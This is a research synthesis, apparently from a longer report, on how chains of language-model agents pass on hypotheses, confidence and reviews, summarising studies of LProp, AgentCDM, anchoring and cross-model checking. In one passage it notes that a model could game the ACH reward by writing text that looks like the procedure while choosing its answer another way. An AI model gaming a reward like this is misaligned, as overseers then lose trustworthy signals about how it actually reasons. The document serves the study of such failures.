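A confidence score of 60% for one answer leaves out how the other 40% should be divided among the alternatives. In *LProp*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the first agent hand over several candidate answers, each with a probability and a compressed extract of the model's internal state. When new evidence arrives, a small trained component updates the probabilities. The first author also led the work on confidence laundering, so the two papers are not fully independent evidence for using internal states.

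In one example, the first agent assigned a 92% probability to answer D on a statistics question and only 5% to B, the correct answer. B rose to 77% after a second solver worked through the problem, and to 87% after another agent checked that work. If the first agent had passed on only D, the update could not have shifted to B. Shi and colleagues picked this example after seeing the results, but it shows why an unlikely answer can be worth keeping.

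LProp gave better answers than four earlier methods on all four sets of questions, with both Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, two open models. Its lead ranged from 0.3 to 12 percentage points. It also used 61% less text on average than a method that stores written explanations and has the model reconsider them. But LProp had trained on at least 512 questions for each test, which probably accounts for some of its advantage.

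Another comparison with Qwen3-8B shows how much the internal states added. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and the summaries were at most about a hundred words long.

| Questions | First agent's answer | Probabilities only | Text summary of the evidence | Full LProp handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, about a passage | 70.9 | 78.1 | 82.5 | 84.0 |
| Yes or no, with searches | 65.2 | 66.7 | 73.3 | 75.2 |
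| Mathematics | 89.5 | 89.8 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| Open questions | 47.9 | 47.3 | 49.6 | 51.4 |

The text summary came within two points of the full method in every test, and those gaps are smaller than the margins of error for LProp's main results. This is good news for most developers, because a short text can go to any model and people can read it. Internal states from one model don't generally work in another, so GPT couldn't pass them to Claude in an arrangement like Microsoft's Critique.

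The summary described the first agent's evidence rather than its doubt. This suggests that a receiving agent may benefit more from knowing the sender's evidence than its level of confidence.

LProp can recover only answers that are already on its list. For open questions, it builds the list from four attempts by the first agent and reserves some probability for "other", but it can't select "other" or identify what that answer might be. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses has the same weakness.

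### An example handoff note

Suppose the researcher agent investigating the stolen customer database has read only the server log and the personnel file. It could write "the employee probably downloaded the database", but the note below would be more useful.

| Part of the note | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Who or what caused the download at 2 a.m.? |
| Leading explanation | The employee did it: 45% |
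| Rivals | An outsider used her password: 35%. A faulty backup: 10%. Something else: 10% |
| Claims with sources | Her account downloaded the database (server log). She had complained about her pay (personnel file) |
| Inference without a direct source | She was the person using the account |
| Evidence that would separate the explanations | The network address behind the login, any phishing email in her inbox, and the backup schedule |
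| Searches so far | Server log and personnel file only. Nobody has checked the three items above |

The percentages are rough judgments, but they give the next agent something to revise. Suppose it looks up the network address and finds that the login came from abroad. It judges that this would happen 5% of the time if the employee was responsible, 50% if an outsider was, 1% if the backup was faulty, and 10% if the cause was something else. Multiplying each figure by the probability in the note gives

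- employee: 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.0225
- outsider: 0.35 × 0.50 = 0.175
- faulty backup: 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001
- something else: 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01.

These add up to 0.2085, so the outsider's share is 0.175 ÷ 0.2085, or about 84%. The employee's share falls to 11%. An agent that had received only the one-line accusation might never have looked up the address.

Naming the source of each claim also helps later agents notice when two conclusions rest on the same log. The list of searches guards against the error American analysts made with the Iraqi trucks, when they mistook their own closer surveillance for increased activity.

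The next agent should write its own note from the log, the personnel file and the new address, instead of shortening the note it received. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models and traced most of the loss between successive agents to summaries of summaries. Writing each summary from the original record removed that loss. If an agent can't reopen the record, a program could copy the sourced claims and their status unchanged. Hu recommends something similar, storing the verification status as data attached to the claim.

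None of these studies tested a whole note like this, and an agent might read all seven rows and still investigate only the first explanation. A developer could check by swapping only the percentages for the employee and the outsider and seeing whether the next agent still looks up the network address.

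## Language models told to weigh competing hypotheses

A handoff note can keep rival explanations in view, but the agent that reads it still has to weigh them. Some developers have borrowed a method for this from intelligence analysts, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). In trials on people, ACH helped analysts recognise useful evidence but did little to make their conclusions more accurate. Many also skipped steps. A developer can train a model to write out every step, so trials on models might test the method more fairly.

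### A model trained to follow ACH

In *AgentCDM*, a 2026 AAAI paper, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to make a group's final decision. Several agents first answer a question separately. The model then reads the question and all their answers and gives a single answer.

Its instructions follow Heuer's procedure closely, including the rule to prefer the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. They also tell the model to review its completed matrix for bias and to try to refute its choice before answering.

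Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In the first stage, the score was

score = format + accuracy + ACH.

The format reward is for separating the reasoning from the answer, and the accuracy reward is for a correct answer. For the ACH reward, the program uses pattern matching to check whether the reasoning contains the steps of the procedure.

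In the second stage, they weaned the model off the written procedure. Removing it all at once made training collapse, so they mixed the full instructions with a simplified version. The probability of showing the full version was

p = ½ × (1 + cos πt),

where t runs from 0 at the start of the stage to 1 at the end. The model therefore saw the full instructions every time at first, half the time at the midpoint, about 15% of the time three-quarters of the way through, and never at the end. A softer reward replaced the pattern matching. It measured how similar the model's reasoning was in meaning to the ACH procedure.

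Neither version of the ACH reward checks whether the marks in the matrix are right or whether the answer follows from them. A model could earn the reward by writing something that looks like ACH and choosing its answer in some other way.

The next table gives the percentage of correct answers on three multiple-choice tests, averaged over five models that supplied the initial answers. (The published averages for voting and the unstructured decider are in the wrong columns, so the figures here come from the individual results.)

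| Who gave the final answer | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 69.2 | 47.9 | 80.6 | 65.9 |
| Vote for the most popular answer | 69.4 | 47.9 | 80.4 | 65.9 |
| Decider with no set procedure | 68.9 | 48.6 | 79.9 | 65.8 |
| The answering model, prompted with ACH | 72.8 | 48.0 | 82.9 | 67.9 |
| Qwen-7B-R1, a reasoning model, prompted with ACH | 78.0 | 58.0 | 87.6 | 74.5 |
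| AgentCDM | 78.8 | 65.2 | 88.4 | 77.5 |

AgentCDM scored on average more than 11 points higher than the single models, voting and the unstructured decider. Zhao and colleagues conclude that structured reasoning makes group decisions more accurate and more resistant to bias.

### How much of the gain came from ACH

The reasoning model in the table had only written instructions for ACH and no training in it, yet it scored close to AgentCDM. On MMLU, it scored 78.9% to AgentCDM's 79.6% when GLM-4 supplied the answers, and 76.8% to AgentCDM's 76.4% when Llama 3 supplied them. It also scored higher than AgentCDM in two of the five comparisons on ARC-Challenge.

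AgentCDM had a large lead only on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options per question, after training on questions of the same kind. Versions trained on MMLU or ARC-Challenge scored 55.0% and 52.0% on MMLU-Pro, below the prompted reasoning model's 58.0%. Training on MMLU-Pro did carry over to the two easier tests, so the model had learned more than just the style of that test.

The deciding model may also have been solving many of the questions itself. On MMLU-Pro, Mistral-7B alone was right 32.5% of the time and Qwen-2-72B 49.2%. AgentCDM scored 61.8% with Mistral's answers and 65.7% with Qwen's, so a gap of nearly 17 points shrank to about 4. If the deciding model had mainly been weighing other models' answers, their quality should have made more difference. A score for the trained model working alone would have settled this, but the paper doesn't give one.

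GPT-4, the strongest of the older models tested, did worse with ACH. It scored 69.0% on MMLU-Pro by itself, 71.2% as a decider with no set procedure, and 64.2% as a decider prompted with ACH. A decider given only the first stage of training, which used the strict ACH reward, also did worse than a plain prompt on all three tests. Zhao and colleagues think that following the procedure rigidly stops the model from generalising. They did not test a decider trained for the same time and rewarded only for format and correct answers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from ACH and how much from the training itself.

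Even a clear improvement would provide little evidence about framing, because multiple-choice questions supply the hypotheses and one is always right. The decider never has to think of an explanation that everyone else missed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on good initial hypotheses. They also measured accuracy but not anchoring. To test for anchoring, they could have given the decider the same answers with a different one first, or marked one as the earlier agent's conclusion, and counted how often its choice changed.

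### Evidence that agents find but don't use

An investigation is a harder test because the agent has to choose what to look at. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, had seven models investigate simulated organisms, each with 20 invented genes, three external signals and three measurable traits. One hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity, had pushed at least one trait out of its healthy range. An agent could block or boost genes, switch on signals and observe the traits. It had to name the fault before it could test a repair.

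The agents were better at repairing organisms than at diagnosing them. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both repaired all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but Opus correctly diagnosed only 55% of them and Sonnet 35%. A repair can succeed without a correct diagnosis because changing a downstream gene can compensate for a fault without correcting it. In a chain, the next agent could easily take a successful repair as proof that the diagnosis was correct.

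Gogleva and colleagues could simulate every possible fault and experiment, so they knew which experiments would separate the true fault from a rival that produced the same initial readings. The available experiments could identify the cause in 53 of 60 organisms. The agents had only a weak preference for experiments that separated the true fault from a rival. In the 43 organisms where an experiment could rule out at least one rival, 24.1% of the agents' experiments did so, compared with 19.2% expected from random choice.

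The agents usually came across useful evidence anyway. In 91% of sessions, the agent ran at least one such experiment before committing itself, and it typically ran another 16 afterwards. Yet even with this evidence, only 30% of the diagnoses in those sessions were right, though that is far better than guessing among about 40 possible faults.

In one session, an agent suspected a fault in gene G008 and tested it in three ways. Every result fit the true fault better than a fault in G008, though none was decisive. The agent ran more experiments and still named G008. It then ran an experiment that clearly contradicted its diagnosis, but it could no longer change its answer.

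To find where the reasoning failed, Gogleva and colleagues gave models records of real investigations with different amounts of help.

| What the model received | Share correct, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two possible causes and what each predicts | 97–100% |
| The full record, two possible causes and what each predicts | 88–100% |
| The full record and two possible causes | 51–74% |
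| The full record only | 37–77% |
| Nothing, so the model had to investigate for itself | 9–58% |

All seven models read the same records, which contained the evidence they needed. They could find the decisive result in a long record and interpret it correctly if told what each cause would predict. When they had to work out the predictions themselves, some did little better than chance at choosing between the two causes. This is the main reason to think the models struggle more with using evidence than with finding it.

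Finding evidence still mattered for the weaker models. GPT-4o diagnosed 9% of these organisms in its own investigations and 37% when it read records that came almost entirely from Opus. Opus diagnosed 58% in both conditions. Agents were also right in 71% of sessions in which they had pushed the true cause both up and down, compared with 4% of sessions in which they had pushed it in only one direction. But an agent that already suspects the right gene is more likely to test it thoroughly, so this doesn't prove that testing in both directions would help the other agents.

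The missing skill is judging how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis, which an agent must do to fill in each row of an ACH matrix. A written procedure makes the agent attempt every cell but can't ensure that the entries are right. An agent that doesn't know how a faulty backup would appear in a server log can fill in the whole matrix and still get entries wrong.

Models were also poor at recognising uninformative evidence. When two causes predicted almost the same result, the models correctly called that result uninformative only 30% to 53% of the time. Usually they chose the cause whose prediction was slightly closer. In a matrix, that mistake would make an uninformative row look diagnostic.

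Gogleva and colleagues did not test ACH itself. They also limited answers about a full record to 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words, which leaves little room to work out two sets of predictions for 20 or more experiments. Newer models with more time to reason may do better. A developer could also supply the predictions, for example from a simulation or a specialist's notes on what each kind of fault looks like.

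### Stopping too early in medicine

In medical cases, models more often fail to ask for the evidence. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, gave 32 models 20 difficult blood cancer cases in three rounds. The models had to request test results one at a time before giving a diagnosis and treatment plan. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, when the genetic results that determine treatment became available. Models that requested more information tended to be more accurate, although this might well be because better models do both.

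Of the first diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 65.6% never became fully right. Braitsch and colleagues treat this as anchoring, but the scoring standard also rose from round to round, so the same broad diagnosis could get full credit at first and only half credit later. For this or other reasons, models that started right ended right 49% of the time, compared with 34% for those that started wrong or partly right. The first diagnosis made a difference, but a smaller one than the 65.6% suggests.

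Recovery also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of its eight poor starts, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of its 14.

Doctors use the term "premature closure" for settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough information. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five models for a similar error by removing the correct option from 495 multiple-choice medical questions. The models had permission to decline if no option was appropriate, but on average they chose a wrong one about 70% of the time, with rates ranging from 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 82% for Claude Opus 4.7.

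In a chain of agents, the true explanation may be missing from the list, and this comes closer to that danger than AgentCDM's tests do. A model that picks the best of four wrong answers would probably also choose from a list of three explanations when all of them are wrong.

Handler and colleagues then told the models that they must abstain unless highly confident, and that withholding judgment was always safer than guessing. The rate of wrong choices fell considerably but was still about 48%. Accuracy on ordinary questions dropped by only about one percentage point for four of the five models. The fifth, Grok 3, became much more cautious and lost more accuracy.

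The study measured something different on open questions from patients and doctors, so its multiple-choice results are better evidence about how models handle hypotheses. A GPT-5.4 judge found premature closure in 30% of answers to 861 ordinary questions and 78% of answers to 191 questions that doctors had written to provoke unsafe advice. The highest rates, 73% to 96%, were for vague questions with no obvious danger, where the judge counted any direct answer that didn't first ask for more details. In one example, a patient reports trembling hands and Grok 3 gives a detailed list of possible causes, some interim advice and a suggestion to see a doctor. A model that lists several causes has hardly fixed on one, though answering this way may be poor medical practice.

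### A library of twelve techniques

Intelligence analysts use other techniques besides ACH. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave models a library of 12 techniques, including ACH, an assumptions check, devil's advocacy and a premortem, in which the analyst assumes that the leading hypothesis is wrong and works out why. They took 988 cases from scientific papers, company filings, reports on computer failures and accident investigations, removed the conclusions, and asked 15 models to propose hypotheses worth investigating.

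Each model worked once without the library and once with it. With the library, the model could choose several techniques and run them in sequence, passing each step's results to the next. Another model then compared pairs of submissions, and the researchers converted its verdicts into chess-style ratings.

The techniques did not consistently help. Kimi K2.5 gained 88 points, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 58, and the average change across the 15 models was almost zero. For comparison, 345 points separated the best and worst entries.

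The published ratings show a pattern that the paper doesn't discuss. On average, the techniques lowered ratings by about 25 points in the three scientific fields and raised them by about as much in finance, computer failures and accidents. The scientific cases called for a single main hypothesis, while the others allowed several. The techniques may suit investigations better than research proposals because intelligence analysts developed them to compare several explanations of an event. However, the gain for investigations shrinks to about 16 points without Kimi K2.5, and several models still got worse, so developers would need to test the techniques on the specific model they plan to use.

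Zhong and colleagues read some of the models' working and found a problem they call candidate compression, in which a model identified several plausible explanations in its intermediate steps but submitted only a narrow selection of them. Something similar happens when agents summarise one another's work, but here a single model discarded its own alternatives. A program could guard against this by copying every hypothesis that had not been ruled out into the final output.

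The ratings measure how well argued and useful the hypotheses seemed, not whether they were true. Human experts ranked the models in nearly the same order as the judge did, which makes the ratings more credible as a measure of quality. But Zhong and colleagues don't report results for each technique, so we can't tell from their study whether ACH or the assumptions check helped.

### A different method for each agent

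Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, built a system that investigates software faults in Volvo's driverless mining trucks, starting from a short ticket and a recording of the truck's data. In early trials, a single agent tended to adopt whatever cause the ticket's author suspected, or to stop at the first explanation that seemed to fit.

Earlier research had found the same weakness. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) ran 48,000 simulated investigations of faults in cloud computing systems with six open models and identified 16 kinds of reasoning failure. According to Seegers and colleagues' summary, fixing on one hypothesis and failing to revise it were among the strongest predictors of a wrong diagnosis.

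The Volvo system first rewrites the ticket in neutral terms, keeping what the reporter observed and removing any theory about the cause. Several agents then work in separate sessions, each with its own method:

- One builds a timeline and a fault tree, a diagram that breaks the failure down into the conditions that could have produced it.
- One looks for less obvious explanations, partly by asking where and when the problem could have occurred but didn't.
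- One traces the truck's behaviour through the program code.
- One checks whether a recent change to the code introduced the fault.
- If the ticket contained a theory, one more agent receives it and looks for evidence on both sides.

Every hypothesis must come with at least one piece of evidence against it or a statement that the agent found none. The system merges similar hypotheses and ranks them, partly by how many agents proposed each one.

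Seegers and colleagues tested the system on 12 past incidents whose fixes they knew. The system included the correct file among the locations in its top three hypotheses in 10 cases, compared with eight for a single agent with the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, and the same tools. The system typically cost $8.69 per incident, and the single agent $0.94. The two-case difference could be chance, and the single agent might also have improved with nine times the budget.

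A system can find the right file without correctly explaining the fault. Two engineers judged whether any of the top three hypotheses identified the defect. One accepted a hypothesis in nine cases and the other in only four. They didn't rate the single agent's explanations, so it's unknown whether the system's explanations were better.

Two of the incidents show more about framing than the totals do. In the first, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp and sometimes drove onto it. The reporter had noticed the truck briefly exceed its speed limit and blamed the speed control. All three of the single agent's hypotheses followed that theory and missed the defect. The truck searched for dangerous ground only below a certain speed, so briefly speeding had switched the search off. The agent with the fault tree worked this out from the neutral description, which mentioned the excess speed without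 blaming the speed control. But no other agent found this explanation, so the ranking placed it third.

In the second incident, the reporter's theory led to the correct explanation. Only the agent assigned to examine the theory produced that explanation, and both engineers gave it the highest score. Deleting the theory from the ticket would have removed a useful lead. Showing the reporter's theory to only one agent preserved that lead, and in the first incident it protected against a misleading theory.

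The experiment can't separate the effect of the different methods from the effects of the separate sessions and the neutral ticket. To find out, Seegers and colleagues would have to run the system with every agent using the same method, and again with every agent seeing the reporter's theory. Hiding the theory is much easier to copy than using different methods, since it needs only one extra agent.

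### Checking assumptions across handoffs

An assumptions check seems the most direct remedy for a bad framing. Before starting work, an agent lists the assumptions behind the problem description and checks how well the evidence supports each one. For the report headed "insider threat", the list should include the assumption that the employee herself was using her account.

This only works if the agent lists the assumptions that matter, and models may not be good at predicting them. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast 59 basketball games and 15 other events several times each. They compared the forecasts in pairs to find factual questions on which the two differed and whose answers might have changed the conclusion. They also asked a model to name those questions in advance.

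The two lists overlapped less than they would have if the researchers had pooled all the questions and divided them at random. Before one basketball game, for example, the model expected the forecasts to depend on free throws, but one question on which they actually differed was whether a team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. The model had already seen all the scouting reports used in the basketball forecasts, so missing information can't explain the mismatch there.

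Even two sensible lists would overlap less than a random division if they were written at different levels of detail, and "free throws" is much broader than a count of turnovers in one game. The result is therefore less bad than it sounds, but it does show that a list written in advance is a poor guide to where a model's reasoning will vary. Reber and colleagues recommend running the analysis many times and comparing the results.

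That method is also limited, because it finds only the questions on which the runs disagree. If every run starts from the words "insider threat" and keeps that assumption, comparing the runs will never reveal it. In 2002, comparing American analysts' papers would have revealed the dispute over the aluminium tubes but probably not the shared belief that Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction.

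Nobody appears to have tested an assumptions check across several handoffs. Zhong and colleagues came closest, since their models could choose such a check and pass the result to later steps. But they didn't measure the check's effect separately or start any case with a misleading framing, and one model carried out all the steps.

A proper test of an assumptions check wouldn't be difficult. A developer could give a chain of agents the same evidence under two headings, "insider threat" and "cause unknown", and run each version with and without the check after the first agent. If, without the check, the last agent blames the employee in 70% of runs under the first heading and 40% under the second, the heading makes a difference of 30 percentage points. If the rates with the check are 50% and 35%, the difference is 15 points, so the check has halved the heading's effect.

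The employee should be guilty in some of the cases. Otherwise, a check that only made every agent more hesitant would look like a success. The developer should also record whether later agents investigate the listed assumptions, because an agent could write "we assume that she was the person using her account" and pass it on to agents that never look up the network address.

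## A second model working from a clean start

In an assumptions check, an agent questions a framing it has already read. A developer can instead bring in an agent that hasn't seen the earlier work. People use "independent check" for three quite different ways of doing this.

| Check | What the checker receives | Which model |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh-context review | The finished output, without the conversation that produced it | Usually the same one |
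| Cross-model review | The finished output | A different one |
| Independent re-derivation | The question and the evidence, without the output | Either |

Developers often combine a different model with a new session, since a different model nearly always runs in one. But only a model that solves the problem again from scratch reaches its own answer before it sees the earlier one.

### A wrong draft in view

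In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how seeing a failed attempt affects a model's next attempt. They gave reasoning models problems from eight sets, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles. Each model attempted the problems both without any earlier solutions and with one or two wrong ones in its prompt. They instructed the models to verify each solution before writing their own.

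Across the 11 models, a wrong draft typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. The next table gives average accuracy for four of the models on 60 competition mathematics problems.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% |
| Nemotron-32B | 76% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% |

GPT-5 lost only about 3 points, which could be chance with so few problems. It is more than a year old, so current frontier models may be affected even less, but many chains use smaller, cheaper models for some steps.

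The drafts influenced both the models' answers and how they approached a problem. In one puzzle, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. When models saw a wrong attempt, their new expressions were closer to it in structure than the ones they wrote without seeing it.

Accuracy still fell on most of the tests when a model was told that the draft was wrong. Cheng and colleagues found that the Nemotron models largely recovered when they worked out for themselves that the draft was wrong, but GPT-OSS-20B still did badly. Training GPT-OSS-20B to start again after finding an error raised its accuracy on one contest from 17.5% to 40.6%, compared with 51.9% without a draft. The training also made it worse at using correct drafts.

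The main comparison used only wrong drafts, on problems that good open models sometimes failed. In an ordinary chain the earlier answer is often right, and Cheng and colleagues found that correct drafts generally helped. But a checker that reads the draft does worst when the draft is wrong, which is when a check is needed.

### A score from an earlier judge

An agent may receive only a score or a label from its predecessor. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, in 192,000 attempts. In one condition, the prompt included a note that the text was a revision, with an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers had drawn that score at random from below 4, the pass mark, so it contained no information about the text, but they gave the models no indication of this.

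The note lowered the average ratings of seven models by more than chance would explain. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. With the note, the share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude and 14 with GPT-4.1.

Some of this may come from a model rating more strictly after any sign of an earlier failure, rather than from anchoring on the number. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that a previous score of 1.0 had almost the same effect on GPT-4.1's ratings of one piece of creative writing as a score of 3.9. On another text, though, the size of the previous score did matter.

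They used that second text to test two remedies with GPT-4.1. For one, they asked the model to analyze each criterion separately before scoring, and for the other, they told it to disregard earlier scores and attempts.

| Instruction | Rating without the note | Rating with the note | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.25 | 3.82 | 0.43 |
| Analyse each criterion first | 4.46 | 3.83 | 0.63 |
| Disregard earlier scores | 4.50 | 4.04 | 0.46 |

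Neither instruction reduced the drop. But the warning raised the rating given when the note was present from 3.82 to 4.04, so a developer who tested only that condition would conclude that it had worked. These results come from a single text, and the warning did better on a second task.

For that task, GPT-4.1 judged whether 441 messaging campaigns complied with a set of rules. People had already supplied the correct labels, and a small model had mislabeled 222 of the campaigns. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those errors when it saw no earlier label, but only 11.3% when it saw the small model's wrong label. For the campaigns the small model had labeled correctly, the researchers supplied a false label instead, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy on this second group was 74.4% with or without the false label. A gap remained on the first group, where GPT-4.1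 corrected 29.7% of errors without the label and 22.5% with it.

It was reasonable for GPT-4.1 to give the labels some weight, since nobody had told it they were unreliable. But an agent at a handoff usually isn't told how reliable its predecessor is either. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving out earlier scores wherever the workflow allows.

A model's own earlier answers can influence it too, which is one reason to review in a new session. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) set a model's answer to one yes-or-no question, such as "Is chess a sport?", and then asked a related one, such as "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Changing the first answer shifted the second in tests on 22 open models. Armstrong had imposed the first answer, so it gave the model no evidence about chess, although some consistency between related answers is sensible. An agent that reviews its work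 in the session where it did the work has many of its own earlier answers in context.

### Thirty artifacts and 150 planted errors

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) directly tested review in a fresh context and review by a different model. It did not test re-derivation, because every reviewer read the finished work. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each. Reviewers examined every artifact three times under each of ten conditions, for 900 sessions in total.

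Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines precision, the share of a reviewer's findings that match planted errors, and recall, the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose an artifact contains five planted errors, and a reviewer reports four problems, two of which are planted errors. Its precision is 50%, its recall is 40%, and its F1 is about 44%. A reviewer can't get a high F1 by reporting everything that looks slightly odd, or by reporting only one obvious mistake.

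The next table gives six of the ten conditions.

| Reviewer | What it saw | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, new session | Artifact | 32.1% |
| Claude, new session | Artifact | 28.6% |
| Claude, original session | Artifact and the conversation that produced it | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new session | Artifact | 27.0% |
| Claude, new session | Artifact and original request | 23.8% |
| Claude, original session, second review | Everything above and its first review | 21.7% |

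Claude did only 1.5 points better when reviewing in a new session than in its ordinary self-review, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5.4's lead over Claude in a new session wasn't significant either. Only the second review in the original session was clearly worse than a review in a new session.

All the scores are low partly because of how the experiment measured success. A program matched findings to planted errors, so reporting a real defect that nobody had planted lowered a reviewer's precision. The program also compared the words in each finding with Korean descriptions of the errors, but Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English in the first round of new sessions, so the program may have missed some of Claude's correct findings.

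The 1.5-point figure depends on Song's decision to exclude one of the three rounds of self-review. When Song audited the records, 92% of that round's findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the result files. Song couldn't confirm that a model had produced them, and excluded all 30 sessions. That round scored 19.4%, the lowest of the three. Including it would lower the self-review score to 24.5% and make a new session look about 4 points better. Song also excluded 14 cross-model sessions that had crashed or returned unreadable output, leaving 856 sessions.

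The first version of *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), an earlier report on the same Claude sessions, was more favourable to a new session, presenting it as better than all three alternatives that used Claude. But the statistical tests covered only the first round, in which the new session scored 37.2% and self-review 25.7%. In the second round, self-review was ahead by 28.6% to 25.0%. The first version also wrongly stated that the ranking held in every round, an error Song has since corrected. After the correction, the new session still had an advantage over a second review in the same session.

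### Two reviews, and who does them

Song found a clearer difference between pairs of reviews. A review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, both done in new sessions with only the artifact, together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%). Two reviews by Claude together found 64 (42.7%). The difference was statistically significant, but these figures come from Claude's best round. Across the other combinations of rounds, the mixed pairs found as few as 45% of the errors and the Claude pairs as few as 30%.

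Most of the gain might have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Claude Opus 4.6, rather than from different models noticing different things. In the artifacts with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of the 145 errors and a mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be chance.

Having GPT-5.4 write 30 artifacts too would help to separate the two explanations. If mixed pairs found more errors in both sets of artifacts than two reviews by the model that wrote them, GPT-5.4's greater ability couldn't explain both results.

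There is one hint that using a different model matters. On the tutorials, all six cross-model conditions, including those with the weakest outside model, scored higher than all four Claude conditions. On code, however, Claude in a new session scored highest. Song didn't test these differences for significance, and each is based on ten artifacts.

### What reviewers lose by reading the answer

To find out what a review adds, you also need to compare the result with how well the reviewer would have done alone. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, Zhang and Shrestha (2026) made this comparison with 48 pairs of open models. Both models in a pair separately answered questions on mathematics, general knowledge, code and reasoning. Each then reviewed the other's full answer and wrote a final one.

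In mathematics, Qwen3-8B's review raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 33.2 percentage points, but Qwen alone was 6.4 points more accurate than the two together. Only nine of the 96 combinations of author and reviewer beat the stronger model working alone.

One question was how many numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. These are the squares of the primes up to 31, so there are 11. Llama stopped its list of primes at 29 and answered 10. Qwen answered 11 when working alone. When reviewing Llama's answer, it correctly worked out that the primes had to be below about 31.6, but then copied Llama's list and also answered 10.

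This happened often. The next table covers questions that only one of the two models got right when working alone.

| Who was right alone | Final answer right when the stronger model reviewed | Final answer right when the weaker model reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reviewer | 40% | 17% |
| Only the first model | 76% | 85% |

In a control test, reviewers who saw their own earlier answer instead of the other model's kept more than 90% of the right answers at stake, so the second look itself didn't cause the losses.

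Zhang and Shrestha also told reviewers to solve the question and commit to an answer before reading the other model's solution. In the four pairings they tested, reviewers kept 55% of the answers that only the reviewer had got right, compared with 61% under the ordinary instructions. The other model's solution was already in the prompt, so the answer a reviewer committed to was often not the one it gave when working alone. In the rare cases where a reviewer committed to the right answer and the other model's was wrong, the reviewer almost always kept its answer.

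A developer therefore has to withhold the draft until the second model has answered, rather than just ask the model to ignore it. Two separate calls make this easy.

### Using two separate answers

When two models answer separately, one answer still has to be chosen. Zhang and Shrestha trained a simple program to choose using each model's word probabilities, the length of each answer and similar clues. It was 4.2 points more accurate than having the stronger model review the weaker model's answer, and used 31% less computation. Compared with having the weaker model review the stronger model's answer, it was 2.7 points more accurate and used 18% less computation. Reviewing takes more computation because the reviewer has to read the other model's whole answer.

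The gain over the stronger model alone was only 1.2 points, for nearly twice the cost, and the program had to be trained on questions with known answers. A simple rule that didn't need such questions, choosing the answer with the higher average word probability, scored 3.7 points lower than the stronger model alone. In an investigation with no answer key, two separate answers may be more useful for showing where to look than for choosing between them automatically.

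The models had at most 72 billion parameters, and most worked without extended reasoning. When it was switched on in two mathematics tests, reviewers' accuracy was still about 3 points lower than when they solved the problems alone. Zhang and Shrestha also cite a coding study with more capable systems. Claude's review raised the pass rate of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from 71.6% to 89.7%, but Claude alone passed 91.4%. Microsoft's Critique has a similar structure, so a fair test would compare it with Claude doing the whole task as well as with GPT's unreviewed draft.

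Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) show in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* that a strong checker can still help a weak model. Small models answered mathematics and science problems four times each. When the answers differed, a checker read one solution for each answer and could overrule the most common one. A stronger model as checker raised accuracy by 3.5 to 5.9 points on three sets of problems. When the small models checked their own solutions in a separate call, with the same instructions, accuracy fell by 2.2 to 3.3 points. The second result tests fresh-context review, and in that test a new session wasn't enough to make checking worthwhile.

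The first result comes from a test of cross-model review, and some of the gain may again come from the checker's ability. The checker was told to quote the facts each solution relied on and confirm that the necessary conditions held. Letting the same checker reason freely worked better on all three sets, by as much as 9.2 points. Like the trials of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, this result is discouraging for detailed checking procedures.

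### Checkers that recompute

Some systems have a second agent calculate what the result should be. For work that involves data or code, this comes closest to re-derivation. Recalculating figures from the raw data worked well in Nguyen and Bagci's tests on research papers.

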